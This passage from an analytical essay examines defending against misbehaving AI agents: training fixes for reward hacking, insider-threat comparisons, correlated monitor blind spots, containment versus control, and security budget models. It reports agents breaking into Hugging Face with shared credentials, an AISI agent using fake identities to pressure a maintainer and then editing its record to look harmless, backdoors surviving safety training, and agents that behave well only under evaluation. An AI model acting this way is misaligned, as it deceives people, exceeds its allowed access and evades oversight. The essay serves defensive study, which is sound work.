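Developers can avoid part of the dilemma by fixing the training environment. In the calculation above, probing spread because it was rewarded, and it would have declined if the limits had held. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed, but that some still slip through as tasks become more complex. Closing a loophole also doesn't remove a habit the model has already learned.

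Removing bad examples from the training data often works poorly. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied traits that Google's Gemini had picked up from example answers written by another model. For two of these traits, one of them blackmail in a contrived scenario, they found small sets of prompts where replacing the answers with a different model's removed the trait, but dropping the prompts did not. They still don't know exactly which features of the data pass on such traits.

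Other methods change what a model learns from a bad example. Hu and colleagues propose GRAFT, which sends the weight changes from detected cheating into a separate set of parameters and deletes that set after training. In their experiments, this could also prevent cheating that the monitor had missed, but they tested only small models and simple monitors. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) requested the bad behaviour in the training instructions so that the model would be less likely to learn it as a general habit. This reduced unwanted learning in four settings, all using training on example answers rather than reinforcement learning. Neither result shows that the method would work on an agent like the one behind the July attack.

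The most encouraging evidence comes from training that doesn't resemble the test. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude to give thoughtful advice to users facing ethical dilemmas, without putting the model in a dilemma or giving it tools. This improved the test score as much as training on scenarios that copied the test, using about 1/28 as much text, and the model did better on an automated alignment assessment. The improvement is more credible because the model hadn't trained on scenarios like those in the test. Still, most of these experiments used older models and fictional situations, and Anthropic was assessing its own methods.

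Keeping some monitors out of training, such as monitor B in the table, preserves an independent measurement. OpenAI gave this reason in September 2024 for not training its o1 model's written reasoning to comply with policies. According to a passage quoted in a comment on *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems*, monitoring requires that "the model must have freedom to express its thoughts in unaltered form". The July agents' openness suggests that this restraint is useful.

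This separation is hard to maintain, however. If a developer sees monitor B raise alerts, changes the training and repeats this until the alerts stop, it is selecting for models that B doesn't catch, even though no reward depended on B. Unseen tests become less informative in the same way when developers repeatedly use them to choose between versions of a model. A developer could keep one set of tests for these choices and another only for a final check, perhaps run by an outside body. There is little evidence on how long monitors or tests stay informative when developers use them this way.

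## Which other differences between intruders and AI agents matter?

An outside intruder has to get into a network before doing any damage, but an AI agent starts inside, with tools and credentials from its operator. In that respect it is closer to a dishonest or careless employee. Security teams call the danger from people with legitimate access an insider threat, and after the July break-in several people recommended treating agents the same way.

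In *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), IANS's advisers told companies to give agents only the access they need, credentials that expire quickly and tightly restricted outgoing connections. In October, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued more broadly in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026) that models need not be malicious to pose a risk, because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or come under someone else's control. He wants the controls on a model's access and actions to sit outside the model, and an authorised person to be able to stop it mid-task. Microsoft sells access-management software, but most of this advice is sensible, standard security practice.

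### What insider programmes achieve with people

Programmes against human insiders have a mixed record. Bunn and Sagan (2014), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, noted that insiders commit a large fraction of thefts even from heavily guarded sites. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, 2026) analysed 2,402 cases of fraud at work. A typical scheme ran for 12 months before anyone detected it. More than half of the frauds occurred because the employer lacked internal controls or somebody overrode them. Organisations with anti-fraud controls lost less and found frauds sooner, though they may also have been better run in other ways.

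Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks Global Report* (2026) is more favourable to insider-risk programmes. It reports that they let companies avoid seven incidents and save $8.2 million. The average time to contain an incident fell from 86 days in 2023 to 67. However, DTEX, which sells insider-risk software, sponsored the survey. All 354 organisations surveyed had suffered at least one serious incident in the past year, so the sample excludes any company whose programme had prevented all such incidents.

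### An employee and an agent compared

| | Employee | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Comes with the job and often grows over the years | Whatever tools and credentials the operator gives each run |
| Motive | Money, grievance or pressure, but often just carelessness | Usually finishing the task or scoring well |
| Deterrence | Can lose a job, a reputation or their freedom | Has no job or freedom to lose |
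| Speed | Often months or years | Hours or days |
| Number | Has to recruit accomplices, who may refuse or report it | May run as thousands of copies |

Insider-threat advice about access works better for agents than for people. Few employees would tolerate getting a new credential for every task, but software can issue one for each agent run without slowing anyone down.

The comparison also works fairly well for motive, because insider programmes already have to deal with people who mean no harm. According to Help Net Security's *The $19.5 million insider risk problem*, negligent or mistaken insiders accounted for $10.3 million of the average annual cost in the Ponemon survey, and malicious ones for $4.7 million. Most of the rest came from stolen credentials.

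Tests at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) show that an agent can attempt a lot of damage without a grudge or a bribe. Agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an agent that, while trying to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network, tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and AISI concluded that it did so to complete the task.

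The comparison fails most clearly on deterrence. In the ACFE cases, employers dismissed 68% of the perpetrators and referred 54% of cases to law enforcement, and 72% of those referrals ended in a conviction. These figures don't measure how well punishment deters, because the cases exclude anyone it deterred. But employees at least have a reason to fear punishment. Ending an agent's run doesn't harm the model, and the next run usually has no memory of it. Being caught didn't stop AISI's agent either. When somebody challenged its code in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity.

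A reward-seeking agent behaves better when it expects a monitor to score it. This is the closest AI agents come to being deterred, but it results from training, not fear of punishment. Punishment can still influence the people who build and run agents, so legal penalties may improve safety even if they don't deter the model.

Much of the knowledge about human insiders concerns people, and this part is hard to transfer. *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats*, which draws on 35 years of research, argues that human factors are critical and contrasts them with purely technological approaches. ACFE's figures support this. Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds, and 84% of the perpetrators had shown at least one behavioural warning sign. Refusing to take holidays is one such sign, since a stand-in might notice the fraud. (The 84% doesn't show how useful the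 signs are, because many honest employees also skip holidays.)

An agent doesn't take holidays, and the agents it works with may be copies of the same model. Employees supplied more than half of ACFE's tips, but most of the agents on OpenAI's message board joined the attack on Hugging Face. Tips from outsiders carry over better to AI agents. Customers and vendors supplied almost a third of ACFE's tips, and a stranger's caution stopped the worst of the AISI agent's plans. An operator should therefore make it easy for outsiders to report what its agents do.

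### Harm that breaks no barrier

Employees who steal usually use access they are supposed to have, and agents can do harm the same way. Suppose a company lets an agent pay invoices of up to $10,000, and the agent receives a convincing but false invoice for $8,000 and pays it. The agent used its own credential on the right system and stayed within its limit, so the sandbox is intact and the rule about stray credentials raises no alert.

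Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, distinguishes containment failures (escapes) from authority failures. In a containment failure, such as the attack on Hugging Face, an agent gains access by defeating security controls. In an authority failure, an agent uses access it already has to go beyond its task. AISI's incident was an authority failure, because the institute had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools.

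Bhushan, who designs identity systems for companies, wants every action to carry a verifiable record of who delegated it. Authority should also narrow at each step, so that an agent can never pass on more than it received. For the invoices, the company could issue a credential valid for one supplier, one order and one amount. This would prevent the agent from paying an unknown supplier or paying the same bill twice. It would not help if the order was a mistake, because the credential would then authorise the wrong payment.

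Accounts departments have long had a more useful check. They match each invoice against an order and a record that the goods arrived. They need to, since about a fifth of ACFE's cases involved false or improper bills. For this kind of harm, accounting is a better model than network security.

Narrow authority is harder to define for open-ended work. A company can list the suppliers an agent may pay, but it can't easily list every website an agent might need to solve a hacking challenge. AISI is now adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block actions in real time if they fall outside the task.

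### What the owner of an agent can do

The owner of an AI agent can do something close to three things that an employer can't do with a dishonest clerk: read the clerk's thoughts, return to an earlier moment to see whether the clerk would steal again, and dismiss every clerk with the same temperament.

The most obvious advantage is written reasoning, which can reveal a plan before the agent acts on it and which investigators can search afterwards. In Security Management's *The Authority Gap* (2026), Steve Tidwell, who manages threats for the aerospace and defence industry, proposes storing it in a form nobody can alter, as an aircraft's flight recorder does with flight data. Nadella calls visible reasoning "non-negotiable" but warns that it isn't dependable, because nobody yet knows how to make a model's account of its own reasoning consistently faithful. Even a full set of records may not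 show what an agent understood. AISI reviewed all 122 runs and still can't be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

An operator can use replays to answer some questions that the records leave open. AISI had not told its agents to leave real people alone, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed that instruction. Rerunning the challenge with only that instruction added would show how much difference it makes. But a replay has to simulate the maintainer, and an agent that recognises the simulation may behave differently.

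Operators can test an agent repeatedly to measure how often it misbehaves, which no employer can do with an employee. In AISI's tests, agents took unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 (21%) and one of the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). The comparison is uncertain because the runs influenced one another, as later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left on GitHub.

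Ruling out rare misconduct takes a great many test runs, and some researchers doubt that tests can find the most dangerous agents at all. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) defines an "agentic insider threat" as an agent that behaves correctly under evaluation and misbehaves only in use, then concludes that no test before release can detect one. That conclusion follows from the definition and doesn't show that such agents exist or how common they are. The agents at OpenAI and AISI misbehaved during tests, so they aren't examples. Still, an operator can't rule out such an agent with a clean test result.

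A developer can also retrain its agent to remove an unwanted behaviour, but the agent may only learn to hide it. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) cites an experiment in which several standard training methods together failed to remove a backdoor researchers had planted in a model. A planted backdoor is probably harder to remove than most unwanted behaviours, because its designers wanted it to last. But the experiment does show that a model can keep a behaviour through training intended to make it safe.

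Defenders' greatest advantage with AI agents is perhaps that they can stop every copy at once. AISI ended all its runs and isolated the relevant machines within an hour of the alert, while the companies in the Ponemon survey took an average of 67 days to contain an insider incident. A whole model can also be withdrawn, as when the US forced Anthropic to cut off global access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its two flagship models, according to The Stack's *Microsoft CEO warns over concentrated AI model dependency, “hollowed out” firms*.

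A shutdown on that scale affects every customer who relies on the model, which gives the developer a strong reason to hesitate. It can't reach copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. It also doesn't undo what the agents left elsewhere. AISI, for example, needed GitHub's help to remove what its agents had left behind.

### When defences fail together

Copies of an AI agent share the same weaknesses, while human employees differ in theirs. This undermines a common safeguard in which one employee prepares a large payment and another approves it. The safeguard works because two people are unlikely to make the same mistake, and because a thief has to find a willing accomplice. Losses are much larger when people collude. ACFE's median loss was $324,000 with three or more perpetrators and $55,000 with one. If one copy of an agent prepares the payment and another copy approves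 it, the approval provides much less protection than an independent check would.

The same problem affects defence in depth, the practice of stacking layers of protection so that one stops what another misses. Dung and Mai give the example of ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together only once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they always fail together.

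Real defences usually lie somewhere in between. Suppose a company has three layers, each of which misses 10% of harmful actions. If they are independent, the share that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

Now suppose that some shared cause, such as a blind spot common to all three, defeats every layer in 5% of cases. Each layer still misses 10% overall, so in the other 95% of cases it must miss about 5.3%. The share that gets past all three is then

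0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501, or about 5%.

That is 50 times as many harmful actions. The next table shows what happens when the company adds more layers.

| Defences | Harmful actions that get through |
|---|---|
| Three independent layers | 0.1% |
| Three layers with the shared blind spot | 5.01% |
| Ten layers with the shared blind spot | 5.00% |
| Three with the blind spot, plus one without it that misses half | 2.5% |
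| Three with the blind spot, plus one without it that misses 10% | 0.5% |

Adding seven more layers with the same blind spot stops almost nothing extra, while adding one mediocre layer without it halves what gets through. For an AI monitor, that extra layer might be an access limit or a simple rule applied to the database's login records, since neither depends on a model's judgement. This is a good argument for Nadella's advice to keep controls outside the model.

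To detect the shared blind spot, the company has to run harmful test cases through all the layers and count how many get past every one. If it tested each layer separately, each would show a 10% miss rate whether or not they shared the blind spot. With 100 test cases, it should expect about five to get through all the layers if they share the blind spot and probably none if they are independent. This works only if the test cases include the kind of action that triggers the shared failure.

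### Do AI monitors share the agent's blind spots?

Developers often build their AI monitors from their own models, according to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026). It therefore matters how similar models' mistakes are.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In one dataset of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did accurate models from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from questions whose official answer is wrong, since good models would give the same correct answer and be marked wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become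 more similar as models become more capable, and that AI judges favour models similar to themselves.

Using models from several companies may therefore help less than Nadella's call for "model diversity" implies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on forecasts of 568 events. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

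That last figure suggests that a better way to combine monitors is to raise an alert when any one of them objects, although this would produce more false alarms. When models disagree on an exam question, nobody knows which one to believe, but a company can investigate an alert without knowing which monitor is right. None of these studies tested models on spotting misconduct by agents, so it is unclear how large the shared blind spots are in monitoring.

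A related weakness is easier to fix. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that a model more often overlooks a risky action when the conversation presents it as the model's own previous step. Showing the action in a fresh conversation reduces the problem, and telling the model that it produced the action does not by itself cause the bias. Companies often test monitors on fixed examples instead of the monitor's own actions, which can make a monitor look more reliable than it will be in use.

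### Containment and control

After the summer's incidents, AI companies moved quickly to strengthen their sandboxes and networks. Writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, Ritika Verma argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (2026) that people can't contain or control what they can't see, and that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with AI's capabilities.

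AISI's experience supports her point about detection. Its agents began taking unsanctioned actions on 25 July, and the institute noticed on 28 July only because data was leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. General security monitoring raised the alert, since nobody had built a monitor to watch the tests as they ran. An agent that contacted strangers over an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer.

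Verma's claim is too strong if it means that containment always needs detection. A sandbox with no network route keeps an agent off the internet even if nobody is watching. But without detection, the operator won't know if the agent is trying to leave or if somebody has opened a route by mistake.

Poor detection also weakens plans that depend on early warning. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes warning levels that run from isolated incidents, through repeated ones, to a state in which corrective measures no longer work. An undetected incident can't raise the level, so a low level may mean that agents are behaving well or that monitoring is poor.

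Authority failures are the clearest support for Verma's distinction. The agent that pays false invoices is contained, and its operator can stop it at any time, but the operator has no reason to until somebody checks the payments.

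## How should effort be divided among the three?

Checking every payment an agent makes takes staff time that a company could instead spend on a stronger sandbox or a better monitor. Security teams have made choices like this for decades, but their budgets offer little guidance on how to divide the effort.

### Gartner's forecast and later budgets

The research firm Gartner (2016) forecast that companies would spend 60% of their security budgets on rapid detection and response by 2020, up from less than 30%. Gartner (2018) repeated the figure, although Gartner (2016) had noted in a market report that many practitioners still preferred to buy preventive measures.

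US civilian agencies report their cybersecurity budgets by NIST function, which allows a rough check. The 2021 shares in the table come from the White House's *Cybersecurity Funding*, the 2022 shares from its *Information Technology and Cybersecurity Funding*, and the shares for the last two years from its budget for 2024.

| Budget year | Protect | Detect and Respond together |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 32% | 36% |
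| 2022 | 39% | 28% |
| 2023 | 41% | 24% |
| 2024 | 42% | 24% |

The share for detection and response never came near 60%, and it fell after 2021. Spending under Protect grew from $2.7 billion to $5.1 billion over the same period, during which a presidential order required agencies to adopt zero trust. These figures cover agencies, not companies, and some of the money under Respond probably pays for investigating cybercrime in general. Still, the figures show no sign of the shift Gartner expected.

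The following year's edition, the White House's *Information Technology and Cybersecurity Funding* (2024), appears to have swapped the labels for Protect and Detect. For 2024 it lists $1.1 billion for Protect and $4.9 billion for Detect, while the earlier edition had $5.1 billion for Protect and $1.3 billion for Detect. If so, detection and response take 22% of the money, not the 56% that the printed labels imply.

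Private surveys can give very different answers. Security Magazine reported in April 2020 that prevention received 21% of budgets, while detection, containment, recovery and remediation received 79%. It took the figures from Ponemon Institute's *The Economic Value of Prevention in the Cybersecurity Lifecycle* (2020), which surveyed 634 practitioners and was sponsored by Deep Instinct, a seller of prevention products. The survey defined prevention narrowly, as stopping an attack before any malicious process runs, and counted work to prevent future attacks as remediation. NIST would put much of that work under Protect. Respondents also mixed the categories, since the product they most often used to prevent attacks was endpoint detection and response.

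The survey's estimate of the savings from prevention is also doubtful. Ponemon calculates that preventing a phishing attack would save $682,650, because only 18% of the attack's cost goes on prevention. But 18% is also the share of respondents who stopped their phishing attack at the prevention stage. The two percentages match for all five types of attack, which suggests that Ponemon used one set of answers for two different questions.

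Most companies don't budget by function. According to IANS's *What are the Top Security Budget Spend Priorities?* (2025), staff take 39% of security budgets, software 29% and outsourcing 12%. Tools for security operations, which serve detection, response and compliance, are the largest software category but make up less than 5% of the whole budget. A salary can also span functions, since an analyst who writes access rules and investigates alerts works on both prevention and detection.

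Gartner (2025) now forecasts the opposite shift. It expects "preemptive" products, which use AI to anticipate and stop threats before they materialise, to replace standalone detection and response and to grow from less than 5% of security spending in 2024 to 50% by 2030. The earlier forecast's record is a good reason not to base a budget on this one.

### How much is worth spending in total?

Gordon and Loeb, in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002), treated security as an investment with diminishing returns. In their model, L is the damage from a successful attack multiplied by the chance that somebody attacks, and v is the chance that an attack succeeds. A company that spends nothing more expects to lose vL. If it spends z, the chance of success falls from v to S(z, v), and the net benefit is

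(v − S(z, v)) × L − z

The company should keep spending as long as another dollar reduces the expected loss by more than a dollar.

Suppose the expected loss is $1 million a year, and spending z dollars divides it by 1 + z/250,000.

| Spending | Remaining expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $125,000 | $667,000 | $792,000 |
| $250,000 | $500,000 | $750,000 |
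| $500,000 | $333,000 | $833,000 |
| $750,000 | $250,000 | $1,000,000 |

The best choice is to spend $250,000, or 25% of the expected loss. Another $250,000 would save only $167,000.

Gordon and Loeb showed that for two broad classes of curve, including this one, the optimal amount to spend on security never exceeds 1/e (about 37%) of the expected loss. Active Cyber (2026) still presented that figure as a benchmark for planning security budgets.

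The 37% bound doesn't hold for every curve that meets the model's conditions. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (2006), constructed curves for which the best spending is close to 50% of the expected loss. In the limiting case, spending z dollars against an expected loss of $1 million leaves a share (1 − z/1,000,000)² of that loss. The best spending is then $500,000, which leaves an expected loss of $250,000. By relaxing one technical condition, Willemson brought the best spending close to 100%, which happens when every dollar removes nearly the same amount of risk until none is left. Willemson credits Kjell Hausken with the first counterexamples, which departed further from the original assumptions. However, *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), which Gordon and Loeb wrote with a co-author, notes that mathematicians have extended the 37% result to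 many more curves.

The 37% rule is therefore only as reliable as the assumed curve, and no one seems to have measured the right curve for an AI agent. Willemson's curves may better fit some measures, such as removing a shared server, which closes that route completely.

The model also can't show how to divide a budget among the three functions. It treats the damage from a successful attack as fixed, so it leaves out response, which is meant to reduce that damage. It also counts only the company's own losses, whereas Hugging Face suffered much of the damage in July. If a breach in the example above would cost outsiders another $1 million, a company that considered only its own losses would still spend $250,000, although the best amount for everyone together would be about $457,000.

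### A simple model of yearly loss

A different formula makes it easier to compare the functions. The numbers that follow are invented, and the units of harm are arbitrary.

Yearly loss = attempts × share that pass prevention × (1 − detection rate × successful-response rate) × harm per case

Suppose a company's agents make 100 harmful attempts a year, of which 10% pass prevention. The company detects 80% of those and stops half of the detected cases in time. Each case it doesn't stop causes 1 unit of harm. Ten attempts get through, the company detects eight and stops four, and the other six cause harm:

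100 × 0.10 × (1 − 0.80 × 0.50) × 1 = 6

| Change | Yearly loss |
|---|---|
| None | 6.0 |
| Detection rises from 80% to 90% | 5.5 |
| Response rises from 50% to 75% | 4.0 |
| Share passing prevention falls from 10% to 5% | 3.0 |
| Response rises from 50% to 90% | 2.8 |
| Detection and response both rise to 90% | 1.9 |
| Both rise to 90%, and only 5% pass prevention | 0.95 |

Raising response to 90% gives the lowest loss of any single change in the table, but it is also the largest improvement to any one function, since it cuts failed responses to a fifth of their previous number. A fairer comparison is to halve the failures of each function, which reduces loss by 3 units for prevention, 2 for response and 0.5 for detection.

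Detection does so little here because its value depends on response. The two rates multiply, so if staff never act on alerts, the loss is 10 whether the company detects half of the cases or all of them. OpenAI had this problem on 27 June, when a correct alert went off and the run continued. An extra percentage point of detection saves 0.05 units when response succeeds half the time and 0.09 units when it succeeds 90% of the time. If detection and response cost about the same to improve, a company should work on whichever is weaker.

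Prevention doesn't depend on the other two in this way. Even with no detection or response, halving the share that passes prevention cuts the loss from 10 to 5. The formula therefore doesn't support the claim by Sid Deshpande, an analyst at Gartner (2017), that "prevention is futile unless it is tied into a detection and response capability". However, good detection and response do make further prevention less valuable. The same halving saves 3 units at the start, but only 0.95 once detection and response have both reached 90%.

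### What the model leaves out

The formula leaves out what each measure costs. If halving the share that passes prevention costs ten times as much as a year of response drills, the drills may be the better use of the money. The formula also leaves out the burden of false alarms and the loss of legitimate work that a strict sandbox blocks.

A single response rate hides differences between actions. By Schwartau's rule, response succeeds only if detection comes early enough, so it can't succeed against an action that is instant and irreversible. Suppose two of the ten cases that pass prevention are of this kind. If detection and response each work 90% of the time for the other eight, the loss is 3.5 instead of 1.9. Even perfect detection and response would leave a loss of 2, which only better prevention can reduce.

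Average harm can also mislead. If nine of the ten cases cause 0.5 units of harm each and the tenth causes 5.5, the average is still 1. But if the company stops four of the small cases and misses the large one, the loss is 8, while the formula gives 6. This matters for agents because the most capable ones may be both the most harmful and the hardest to detect.

The formula also treats the rates as independent and fixed. The rates are correlated if several layers share a blind spot, and they change over time if agents adapt to the defences. OpenAI recommends overlapping, independent controls for each security objective, across prevention, detection and mitigation, so that agents would have to get round all of them at once.

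Finally, the formula undervalues detection because it covers only one year. It gives a late alert no value, but Uber learned from late alerts about leaked credentials which preventive check to build.

### Isolation, detection or behaviour first?

Some people who have studied the 2026 incidents would start with isolation. Horatau's description of the Hugging Face break-in as an ordinary isolation failure suggests the same priority. Blocking a route stops an agent from using it whatever the agent's aims, and the operator can test the block before the run begins. OpenAI's new design for its research clusters is based on the assumption that agents may take over any single machine or service. It therefore has independent layers of network controls at the sandbox and the cluster, and is meant to stop workloads from changing their own network boundaries.

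Most useful agents can't be fully isolated because they need some access. A coding agent without a network route can't install packages, and a payments agent that can't reach the bank is useless. Isolation also doesn't prevent harm that an agent can do with the access it needs, such as paying a false invoice.

Verma's complaint that detection has lagged behind containment supports putting detection first. The formula also supports this when a company is ready to respond but detects very little. With detection at 10% and response at 90%, the loss is 9.1. Raising detection to 80% cuts it to 2.8, while halving the share that passes prevention cuts it only to 4.6. Detection also lets the company learn the other numbers, a benefit the formula doesn't capture. A company that detects almost nothing can't know whether its agents make ten harmful attempts a year or a thousand.

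The third option is to change the agent's behaviour, through retraining or better instructions, so that it makes fewer attempts. OpenAI tested how readily a model attacks systems outside its task and found, in preliminary results, that the instructions and software used in the production version of ChatGPT could cut this tendency more than 100-fold, which matches the result for Codex. In the formula, making attempts 100 times rarer cuts the loss from 6 to 0.06, far more than any change in the table.

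The 0.06 figure may be too low. OpenAI was testing its own products, and it reports how far the tendency "can drop", which may not be the typical result. The remaining attempts may also come from the most persistent agents. If one attempt is left, with a 50% chance of passing prevention and a 20% chance of detection, the loss is 0.45, which is still less than a tenth of the original.

The number of agents matters too. If only a hundredth of the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face had done so, there would still have been seven. Those seven would have had far fewer partners and might have achieved nothing, but one agent was enough to find and share the 14 credentials. A lower rate of misconduct also doesn't help much if the operator runs 100 times as many agents.

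For an agent that could reach other people's systems, isolation should come first, because the operator can check a barrier in advance more easily than it can check a model's behaviour in every situation. The operator should add clear instructions at the same time, since they take almost no effort. However, instructions that make a model more cautious may make some tests less informative. A laboratory measuring a model's full hacking ability may not want them, so it needs the strongest isolation for those tests.

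### The weight each function gets in two plans

OpenAI's plan after the incident has 34 measures in four parts: securing the research infrastructure, monitoring written reasoning, aligning the models, and responding to incidents. The next table sorts these measures and the ten official practices of NIST, NSA and CISA by main purpose.

| Main purpose | OpenAI's measures | Official practices |
|---|---|---|
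| Isolation, access limits and security testing | 9 | 1 |
| Changing or evaluating the model's behaviour | 13 | 0 |
| Detection | 5 | 2 |
| Response and recovery | 7 | 4 |
| Reporting to others | 0 | 3 |

These counts roughly indicate emphasis, but they don't measure spending. Rebuilding a network may cost more than a dozen changes to training, and the single official practice on technical controls contains ten recommendations. Some items could also go in another row. For example, OpenAI's plan lists its tool for halting evaluations under monitoring, but it appears under response here.

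Even so, measures aimed at the model itself are the largest group in OpenAI's plan, while most of the agencies' practices concern what happens during and after an incident. This is partly because OpenAI can retrain its models and the agencies were writing about incident management.

The difference in reporting is more worrying. OpenAI's plan mentions notifying affected parties only as one of several decisions that need an owner. Prompt notification reduces the harm per case in the formula, because a victim that knows what happened can revoke the right credentials sooner. The agencies are right to make reporting its own stage, especially since the company that pays for notification is usually not the one that benefits.

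### Research budgets and operating budgets

A research budget can reasonably have different priorities from an operating budget, because it pays for methods that many organisations may be able to use later, while an operating budget pays for protecting one organisation now.

In the worked example, raising detection from 80% to 90% saves a company 0.5 units a year, which is too little to justify spending 20 units to develop a monitor that does this. But if 1,000 companies in the same position could use the monitor, it would save them 500 units a year in total, which would easily justify the expense. No single company has a good reason to pay for the monitor unless it can sell it to others, which is an argument for public or shared funding.

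Security teams already know how to limit credentials, separate networks, keep backups and staff an on-call rota. An organisation that lacks these mostly needs money and staff time, not new research. Other problems, such as correcting a model without teaching it to hide its misconduct, don't yet have a solution. NIST, NSA and CISA also list using AI to attack-test critical systems as an area for future work.

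A research funder might therefore put most of its money into detection and model behaviour, while the companies it hopes to help spend most of theirs on isolation and response. The benefit of detection still depends on response. In the example, even a perfect monitor leaves a loss of 5 units if response succeeds only half the time, so researchers should measure both how many cases the monitor catches and whether an alert leads somebody to stop the agent in time.

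### A laboratory, a company and a small team

The right division also depends on which numbers in the formula an organisation can change.

| Organisation | What it can change | What to pay for first |
|---|---|---|
| AI laboratory | Everything, including the model | Isolated tests and training, then monitoring with authority to pause |
| Company using agents | Instructions, access, records and response | Narrow credentials, then a response team that can end runs |
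| Small team | Instructions, access and backups | Disposable environments without valuable credentials |

A laboratory often runs new models whose behaviour it doesn't yet know, sometimes with safeguards switched off. It can't assume harmful attempts will be rare, so it needs strong isolation before it has evidence of danger. It also has the best access to a model's written reasoning and can stop every copy of the model, so effort put into detection and response is unusually productive there. Only the laboratory can retrain the model, so most research on behaviour has to happen there or with its cooperation.

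A company that rents its model usually has some security staff already. According to IANS, two-thirds of security programmes use an outside provider of managed security services, and mid-sized companies are especially likely to. A provider may notice that an agent has logged in to a database, but it can't tell whether the login belonged to the agent's task unless the company supplies that information. The provider also needs permission to end the run. Giving it both the information and the permission should cost much less than buying another detection product, and raises both detection and response in the formula.

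Many of these companies have tight budgets. ISG's *2026 Cybersecurity Study* found that security budgets rose by an average of 5% from 2025, but 58% of respondents said theirs were insufficient for AI-related risks. Narrow credentials are a good first purchase because a company can often use the identity system it already has. Larger organisations can afford to do more. Black Hat MEA's *The state of spending*, which summarises a survey of 628 security chiefs, reports that tools for security operations and identity take a bigger share of software spending as organisations grow.

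A small team can't copy that pattern, because watching alerts has a high fixed cost. Keeping one person on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes more than four full-time staff, however few agents the team runs. Suppose its agents make ten harmful attempts a year and half get past prevention. If the team detects 20% of the ones that get through and stops 20% of those it detects, an average of 4.8 attempts succeed each year. Doubling the detection rate reduces that only to 4.6, while halving the share that gets past prevention reduces it to 2.4.

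The team should therefore run its agents in disposable environments, keep customer data and production keys out of them, and store backups where the agents can't reach them. It can also set automatic limits on running time and spending. For a team with three agents, a false alarm usually means restarting one task.
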